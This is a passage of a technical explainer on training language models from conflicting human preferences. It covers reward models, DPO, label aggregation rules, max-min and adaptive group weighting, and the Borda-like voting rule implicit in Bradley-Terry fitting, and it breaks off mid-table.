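# Combining conflicting human preferences in one language model: methods, losses and tests

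## How models are trained on human preferences, and where disagreement enters

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. Later they train it on human judgments, so that its answers come closer to what people like. In this later step, called preference training, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. People often disagree about which to pick, because some want a short answer and others a thorough one, or because a refusal that seems sensible to one reader insults another. Training still usually produces one model with one manner of answering, which is a compromise among the judges even if nobody chose it deliberately.

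Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to choose that compromise deliberately, or to offer more than one. They deal with conflicts between objectives and conflicts between groups. An objective is one quality on which a response gets a score, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity, and a single person may care about several objectives that conflict. A group is a set of people whose judgments researchers collect or model together. Much of the mathematics is the same in both cases, but the stakes differ because giving a group less means that particular people get less.

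### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the best-known early case of the method. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

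The Bradley-Terry model links such numbers to choices. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, that amounts to minimising the average of

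−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scored several public datasets with one open reward model. In one dataset, the preferred answers averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41; in another, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. The zero point is arbitrary, so these averages can't be used to rank the datasets. Anyone adding the scores of two reward models must first decide how much a point on each is worth.

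### From a score to a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the language model. In this setting the language model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that score well. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, so developers add a penalty for leaving the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. The policy π maximises

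average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of straying. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one.

A small β can nearly eliminate an answer that a large minority prefers. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and 60% of judges prefer A. The Bradley-Terry reward gap that fits this preference is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. With β = 1, the trained policy produces A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time and B only 2% of the time, although 40% of judges prefer B.

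Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The constant Z(x) is very hard to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

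−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

averaged over the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat standard RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO simplifies the engineering and leaves the assumption about people untouched: behind every comparison there is still one score per response.

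Preference training now shapes a smaller part of a model's behaviour than it did in 2022. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip it for agents and for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. In the recipe that Chang and colleagues at Amazon published, RLHF is the last of eight stages, after mathematics, coding and tool use, and is used to improve open-ended quality that no program can verify. It still raised the model's win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. People's tastes also diverge most over this kind of quality. The Amazon team collected no new human labels and used a reward model that others had released, so any compromise between conflicting preferences was already in that model.

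Many methods for combining preferences need several fine-tuned models. At GPT-3's size, each expert, a copy fine-tuned for one objective or one group, would take 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reduce the storage needed with low-rank adapters. They freeze each original parameter matrix W₀ and train only a correction, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, which holds about 151 million numbers, a correction of rank 4 (B with four columns, A with four rows) holds 98,304. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. At GPT-3's size an adapter took 35 megabytes, and a hundred adapted models would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Developers can also add BA into W₀ after training, so that the model runs as fast as the original.

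### Three reasons two judges differ

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, whereas random choices would give 50% agreement. The rate was about the same in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project. The disagreements, about a quarter of comparisons, are a mix of three kinds.

Some disagreement between labelers is error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, count as errors the labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. Such errors partly cancel out when labels are combined. When the summarization team took the most common label among three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, though a taste that most labelers share with the researchers would have the same effect, so the rise is not an exact measure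 of error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think the problem is not limited to such mistakes. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Labelers may also read the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. If the resulting inconsistency leans in one direction, collecting more data does not remove it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

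People may also share the same objectives but weight them differently. Two readers can agree that one answer is more thorough and the other quicker to read, value both qualities, and still choose differently. This seems to be very common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they classified. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge more or less harshly, played a part in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes.

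Some people also want opposite things from a model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but for a poorer student it may be the most important part of the answer. Changing how much everyone values brevity or accuracy would not reconcile the two groups.

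In practice, it is hard to tell whether two readers weigh the same goals differently or want opposite things. A reader who prefers a refusal may put more weight on harmlessness, or may think that what the other reader calls help is harm. It is also unclear how much of the measured disagreement reflects settled views. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to individual taste, but they classified cases by reading the prompts and responses, which cannot distinguish a lasting preference for short answers from a choice made on the spot.

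A single reward model treats these kinds of disagreement identically because the comparison data don't record where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 comparisons favour A over B. Everyone may slightly prefer A but often make mistakes, or 600 people may care more about thoroughness and 400 more about brevity, or 600 may hold a view that A defends and 400 the contrary view. The data are the same in all three cases, so the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is always 0.405. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including noise, the annotator's identity and the criterion in use. The criterion is hidden in this way when a reward model is trained on all of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged one part of it for helpfulness and another for harmlessness,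 but the model's input doesn't include which criterion they used.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted similar score gaps for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs with high agreement. This was true whether the models were trained on majority labels or on every annotator's label. A small gap could in principle flag a contested pair, but in these models it was not a reliable sign of one.

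### Preference weights and the trade-offs they reach

To make a compromise explicit, one writes it down as preference weights: non-negative numbers w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one and say how much each objective or group counts. The simplest use is a weighted sum of rewards,

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

which then takes the place of the single reward in RLHF. Weights of this sort exist even when nobody writes them down. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when gathering training data, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. That is a change of weights by instruction sheet.

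Suppose three models have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). None of them matches or beats another on both objectives. If no other model does better, they form the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted sums are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55, so the middle model scores highest. It still does when the weight on helpfulness is anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.57. Above that range the first model scores highest, and below it the third does.

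If the middle model's scores drop to (0.5, 0.5), it is still on the front, since neither extreme beats it on both objectives. But no weighted sum will select it, because one of the extremes scores at least 0.55 under any weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that fixed weights cannot find points where the front bends inward. This matters less if one only wants a good average, since tossing a coin between the two extremes would average (0.55, 0.55), which beats the middle model on both objectives. But each answer would then strongly favor one objective.

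The usual single number for comparing whole fronts is hypervolume, which Lu and colleagues define as the volume of the region that lies below at least one point of the set and above a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. For the original three models and the reference point (0, 0), the region splits into three vertical strips. Its height is 0.9 from 0 to 0.2 on the helpfulness axis, 0.6 from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.2 from 0.6 to 0.9. The strips have areas of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.06, for a total of 0.48. Without the middle model, the total falls to 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32.

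Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With a reference point of (0.2, 0.2), the same three models have a hypervolume of 0.16, and the two extremes alone have a hypervolume of zero. *Panacea* (2024) uses a fixed point that every evaluated solution beats, whereas *APEX* (2026), on vision-language generation, uses the untrained base model's scores for its main results and other points elsewhere. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. The measure also ignores which weights produced which point, so a model can have an excellent hypervolume even if it gives brief answers to users who ask for thorough ones and thorough answers to users who ask for brief ones.

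### What a pluralistic model would do

A Pareto front describes trade-offs among scores, but it doesn't determine what a model should do when a user asks about something on which people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possibilities, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

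Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep access as it is. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a stated perspective. If told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it argues consistently from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in some reference population do. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent, repeated sampling should return the three positions in about those shares.

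These demands can conflict. A model that samples one position per conversation may match the city's shares perfectly while showing each user a single view. A model can also match the overall shares while getting each group's shares wrong. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, one 80% in favour of some option and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Ordinary preference training does not seem to help with distributional pluralism. Almost all the models that Sorensen and colleagues tested matched human survey answers less closely after alignment training than before.

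### Where preferences can be combined

Developers can combine preferences at four points between a person's judgment and the model's answer. The earliest is in the labels and rewards, where they take a majority vote or a weighted sum of reward models and train one policy on the result. The finished model takes relatively little compute to run, but the trade-off is set before training, and changing it requires another training run. Collecting more varied judgments does not by itself change that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can attend to diversity and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

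Developers can train a separate model, or expert, for each objective or group and merge the experts' parameters into one model. They can then choose the preference weights after training, but the method assumes that a model with parameters halfway between those of two experts will behave like a compromise between them. Output mixing keeps the experts separate and combines their next-token probabilities or finished answers during generation, so every reply requires running several models. A third option is to train one model that takes the preference weights as part of its input. A user or developer can then change the trade-off for each prompt without storing or running several experts.

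## Combining annotators' labels and groups' rewards before training

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to settle it before training the model. A developer can choose what label to record when several people judge the same response differently, or fit a reward model to each group and combine the scores into the one number that training maximises. Even if the developer does neither, preferences may still be combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative set of contractors implicitly applies an aggregation rule.

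### Rules for labels

Suppose three people rate how far they agree that a response is toxic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and answer 1, 1 and 5. A developer can keep all three ratings and train on them. Majority vote discards the 5 and records a 1. Averaging gives 2.33, which rounds to 2, a rating that nobody gave. Random choice keeps one person's rating, which will be the 5 a third of the time. Full consensus keeps only the items on which everyone agrees, so it drops this one.

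The rules also give the model different evidence about how divided people are. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and all the labels stay in the data, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.405, as in the earlier example. After a majority vote, every label for the pair favours A, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Random choice preserves the 60% on average, but it leaves fewer labels and so more noise. Full consensus removes contested pairs from the data, so the model's behaviour on them depends on what it learned from the pairs that judges agreed on.

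A developer can also put the strength of agreement directly into the loss. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, modify DPO this way. Write Δ for the quantity inside the DPO loss, the amount by which training has raised A relative to B, and μ for the strength of the consensus in favour of A. The loss for the pair becomes

−μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ)

With μ = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. With μ = 0.6, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.6, as it would be if the developer had kept 60 labels for A and 40 for B. Pan and colleagues rank annotators by closeness to the consensus and give most of the weight to those in the middle, rather than using the plain vote share for μ. With their settings and four annotators, the annotator furthest from the consensus gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, which is odd for a method meant to preserve minority views.

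In one test, Pan and colleagues used four language models in place of human annotators and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with different rules for combining the labels. On pairs with high agreement, the model picked the preferred response 78.5% of the time after a majority vote, 81.5% after the best of three other voting rules (the Borda count tied with majority vote), and 85.5% after their own aggregation method. On contested pairs, their measure gives higher scores to predictions closer to 50%, and their method scored 0.869 against 0.824 for majority vote. A model that predicts 50% gets the maximum score even if the annotators split three to one, so the measure detects little besides overconfidence.

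### The label rules tested on human ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared all five rules on real ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the online platform Prolific. Each person rated five prompt-response pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all touched on gender, and an uncensored model wrote the responses so that raters would see some offensive ones. About three people rated each of the 1,761 pairs, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

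The team then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings under each rule. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1. Compared with before fine-tuning, toxicity fell by 0.242 with all ratings kept, 0.229 with averages, 0.158 with majority vote, 0.146 with random choice and 0.039 with full consensus.

Some of this is probably due to the amount of data. Keeping everything gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the rules that record one label per pair give at most 1,761. Full consensus leaves roughly 260 pairs, and any dataset that small might have produced a weak result. Averaging is a more informative comparison because it gives the same number of labels as majority vote, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

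Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Their results may show only that majority vote discards how strongly people felt. With about three raters and five categories, ties must also be common, and the team broke them at random. Majority vote therefore often amounted to a random choice, which would explain why the two rules scored almost the same. The experiment on rating scales is consistent with the idea that strength of feeling matters. With every rating kept, collapsing five categories to three reduced the effect from 0.242 to 0.225, and collapsing them to two reduced it to 0.198.

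The choice of raters also affected the results, though less than the method of combining their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. By comparison, the gap between keeping all ratings and using a majority vote was 0.084.

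These differences match how leniently the groups rated responses. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. Conservatives were more likely than liberals, and Black participants more likely than White participants, to call a response emotionally aware. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other, so a model trained only on men's ratings still combines conflicting judgments. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

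In the last experiment, Ali and colleagues studied a conflict between objectives by pooling the toxicity and emotional-awareness data and comparing DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of sampled answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. The experiment tested only one setup for each algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how they compare in general. The comparison with training on a single objective may be more informative. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when trained on the toxicity data alone, so adding the second objective lost about a third of that reduction. Pooling made almost no difference to emotional awareness, which rose by 0.083 when DPO was trained on that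 data alone.

Lower toxicity scores do not show that a model represents its raters. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer using a single definition of toxicity. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but the participants never rated the trained models' answers. If men find the same responses less toxic than women do, a model that accurately reflects men's judgments could score worse because it should allow more of those responses. Testing representation would require asking people in each group which model's answers they prefer. The experiment establishes only that, in this pipeline, keeping or averaging ratings lowered one automated toxicity score more than voting did, which is narrower than Ali and colleagues' claim that inclusive approaches improve safety.

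### Rules for group rewards

A rule for combining labels does not guarantee any particular group a tolerable result. To provide that guarantee, a developer needs to know how each group fares. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical approach is to cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fit a separate reward model to each cluster. A rule then combines the groups' rewards.

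Suppose group A is 60% of people and group B is 40%, and there are three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Utility to A | Utility to B | Average over people | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Averaging picks X. The max-min rule, which makes the worst-served group as well off as possible, picks Z. The maximum rule scores each option only by the reward of its best-served group, so X and Y tie and Z, the compromise, ranks last.

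Two serious arguments support X. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to widely accepted axioms that justify adding up users' utilities, and someone who did not know which group they would belong to could expect more utility from X than from Z. But X gives group B nothing, and B will keep getting nothing if the groups divide the same way across many prompts.

The average also depends on how the developer weights the groups. If groups were weighted by size and A's share of the population were between 45% and 55%, averaging would pick Z. It would also pick Z if each group counted equally, because X and Y would then each average 0.50. Two developers who both average the groups' rewards can therefore train models that favor different options.

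Both rules assume that rewards are comparable between groups, but only the max-min rule depends on where each group's zero point is set. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a developer could subtract 1 from all of B's utilities without changing B's preferences. The averages become 0.20, 0 and 0.15, so averaging still picks X. The minimums become −1, 0 and −0.45, so the max-min rule now picks Y, B's favourite. Anyone using the max-min rule has to decide which scores on different groups' scales are equally good, and this can't be determined from the comparisons.

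The developer can take the minimum over the groups' average rewards or over their rewards for each answer. If a policy answers X half the time and Y half the time, each group averages 0.50, so the minimum of the averages is 0.50. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each answer, the policy always scores 0, because each answer gives some group 0. The per-answer minimum therefore requires every answer to be a compromise, while the minimum of the averages also allows the policy to favor different groups in different answers.

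### Average, minimum, maximum and adaptive weights in practice

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules for combining groups' rewards. In federated learning, participants keep their data on their own machines and send only results to a central server. In this study, the server's model produces answers, each group scores them locally, and the server combines the scores and updates the model.

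The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which include 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A version of Google's Gemma with about 2 billion parameters predicted how "a typical group" would answer each question, giving either a share for every option or a ranking of the options. Each country's reward measured how close the prediction came to that country's answers, as estimated by a small predictor trained on the survey. The model's input did not identify the country whose reward would be used, so the model had to give one answer for all of them.

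The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that have done badly so far. If h is a group's record of past scores, its weight is

α = exp((1 − h) / T) / (the sum of the same expression over all groups), with T = 0.1

Two groups with records of 0.5 and 0.6 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The server then computes log(average of exp(α · r)) over the groups, where r is a group's reward and α is its weight. When the exponents are small, the result is close to the average of the weighted rewards.

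The rule switches to a plain average once a fairness index reaches 0.9. For each question, the index is 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. If the groups count equally, X and Y in the three-response example score 0.5 and Z scores 1. A response that gave both groups a reward of 0.1 would also score 1, so the index means little without the rewards.

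The clearest differences came from the ranking task, with a reward that gives partial credit for each option in the right position:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which had the best average and the most even results. But the worst-served country scored highest under plain averaging and lowest under the minimum rule, which is designed to protect it, though all four figures lie within 0.03 of each other. This may be because the minimum rule here works on each question separately, so it doesn't directly maximise the figure in the last column, which compares countries' averages over the whole test.

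On the task of predicting shares, the adaptive rule often acted as a plain average. It does this once the fairness index reaches 0.9, and for two of the three measures the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. When the reward was cosine similarity, one of those two measures, the adaptive and average rules gave almost identical results.

A follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), raised the threshold to 0.99 so that the adaptive weights would stay active for most of training. It tested three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and added OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with demographic groups in place of countries. The adaptive rule now did better for the worst-served group in most settings. On the country data, with Gemma predicting shares, that group scored 0.843 under the adaptive rule, 0.812 under averaging and 0.808 under the minimum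 rule.

The headline result is that the worst-served group scored 28% higher with the adaptive rule than with averaging (0.461 against 0.359) on Gemma's ranking task. Before fine-tuning, the worst-served group scored 0.434, so the adaptive rule's gain over the original model is about 6%. Most of the 28% difference arises because averaging lowered the score.

The adaptive rule also did worse in some comparisons. When predicting shares on OpinionQA, the smallest model averaged 0.823 under the minimum rule and 0.780 under the adaptive rule. In the ranking task, the minimum rule gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score in two of the three models. All of these tests use multiple-choice questions and predicted survey answers, so they don't show how the rules behave when people judge open-ended writing.

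### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early method for training on the worst-off group. It uses expectation-maximization to infer which group each annotator belongs to, so the groups don't need to be known beforehand. The procedure starts with one reward model per group. It first assigns each annotator to the reward model under which their recorded choices are most probable, then retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it. These two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and each annotator belongs to exactly one.

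The policy then maximises

(the lowest of the groups' average rewards) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and makes one reinforcement-learning update using only that group's reward model. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update uses that group's reward model instead.

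In a small test with GPT-2 writing film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews without regard to length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict is easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, and averaging their rewards with slightly more weight on brevity might have produced the same result.

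A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators of two opposed types. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users of one type as of the other predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. After training on that reward model, the policy's answers beat the original model's 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, these win rates were 57.5% and 60.0%. Chakraborty and colleagues used only 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, so the smaller differences are weak evidence, but the minority's results clearly fell as its share shrank.

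The clustering also worked well, sorting every user correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated these users, following instructions to imitate two types. Human annotators are unlikely to separate so neatly, because Ali and colleagues found so much disagreement within each demographic group. *MPO* (2025) lists the method's practical limits as the need for several reward models, compute-heavy reinforcement-learning updates and unstable training.

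### When the worst-off group is small or extreme

The main objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores group size. The earlier example shows this if 1% of the population, taken evenly from A and B, forms a new group, C. C's utility is 0 from X or Y and 0.20 from Z. A fourth response, W, gives A and B 0.25 each and C 0.30. The lowest utility is 0.20 under Z and 0.25 under W, so the rule picks W. Compared with Z, W lowers utility from 0.55 to 0.25 for 99% of people and raises it from 0.20 to 0.30 for the other 1%.

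Group C's score may be low because the group is hard to please, holds views that everyone else finds repellent, or has a reward model that happens to produce low numbers. It may not be badly off in any ordinary sense. If the lowest score controls training, groups also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

Defenders of the rule can answer that averaging has the opposite fault. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a case where an average objective sacrifices a small region of preferences and a worst-case objective over preference weights does not. C also controls training only while it is the worst-off. Under W, A and B are the worst-off, and the rule will not push them any lower for C's benefit. This limits the damage, but A and B have already lost more than half of what they had.

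One way to soften the max-min rule is to give every group some weight. Srewa and colleagues object that max-min training discards the rewards of all groups but one at each step, and their adaptive weights never reach zero. How much this protects the other groups in practice depends on the temperature T. If the groups' records are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.20, the third group gets 94% of the weight at the published setting of T = 0.1, and would get about 42% at T = 1.

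Weighting groups by size is only a partial remedy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), on choosing whose feedback to collect when the budget is limited, sums w · h(U) over the groups, where w is a group's weight, U is its utility and a parameter ρ sets the shape of h. Lowering ρ moves the rule from an average towards max-min. The paper shows that for a sufficiently negative ρ, the weighted and unweighted rules choose the same max-min allocation.

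The same happens in the four-response example. With the common choice h(U) = U^ρ / ρ and population shares as weights, Z beats W at ρ = −20 but loses to it at ρ = −21, even though group C is only 1% of people. Weighting groups by size can protect the majority under a moderate rule but not under a strict max-min rule.

A rule can instead compare each group's shortfall, which is the gap between its reward from a given response and the highest reward it could get from any of the four. Under Z, group C has a shortfall of only 0.10, while under W groups A and B each have a shortfall of 0.75. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall picks Z. Chakraborty and colleagues define a gap of this kind in their proof that one reward model cannot serve diverse groups, but their training algorithm compares the rewards themselves. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores does not change its shortfalls,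 so the arbitrary zero point no longer matters. Differences of scale still matter, and a group that scores its favourite response far above the others would have the largest shortfall under almost any response.

None of this helps much if the extreme group wants something the developer should not provide at all. *Position* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable floor, applied before any aggregation, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people hold. If a group wants the model to abuse another group, the floor excludes that preference from the calculation, so the group does not become the worst-off group whose reward training must raise. Somebody still has to decide where the floor lies. Averaging and max-min cannot be used to set it, because both start from a list of preferences that already count.

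## What is lost when one reward is fitted to people who disagree

The max-min rule and similar rules require a separate reward for each group. Ordinary preference training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them, so the fitting procedure resolves their disagreements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, shows which voting rule this procedure applies and how much average utility the rule can lose.

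### The voting rule inside a Bradley-Terry reward

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. A wins 60% of its comparisons with either B or C, and B always beats C. If every pair comes up equally often, the average win rates are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C. The Borda count ranks options by this average, so it puts B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative.

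A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same data gives B about 0.31, A zero and C −1.24, which is the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds in general for RLHF, given unlimited data and a free score for each response. The fit is best where a small change in any one score no longer lowers the loss, and at that point every response y satisfies

average win rate of y = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

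Here z runs over the responses sampled for comparison, and a response counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

The fitted scores describe nobody in this population. They imply that A beats B 42% of the time, but people choose A 60% of the time, and each individual chooses it either always or never. No set of scores could fit much better, because matching A's 60% win rate against both B and C would require B and C to score the same, yet B always beats C. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the term "mythical user" for the person such a reward describes.

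Putting B first is defensible, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. It is more awkward that the result depends on which responses the developer happens to sample. B comes first only if C, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below that share, A comes first. A language model that generates many paraphrases of C can therefore move B ahead of A without anyone's preferences changing.

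*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, so that near-copies share their influence. The developer still has to decide which responses count as close. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and puts A first.

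### Preferences that everyone shares

When each response can be scored independently, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so this is no longer guaranteed. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of a response by a parameter and adds up the results. They judged preference training by the standards that social choice theory applies to voting rules, an idea that Conitzer and colleagues, among others, discussed independently in position papers at about the same time.

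Ge and colleagues used two such standards, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can express it. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses can violate both axioms, even when the developer knows everyone's complete ranking.

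A small example in the style of their proof has four responses with two features each:

| Response | Features | Score for 60% of people | Score for 40% of people | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.32 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

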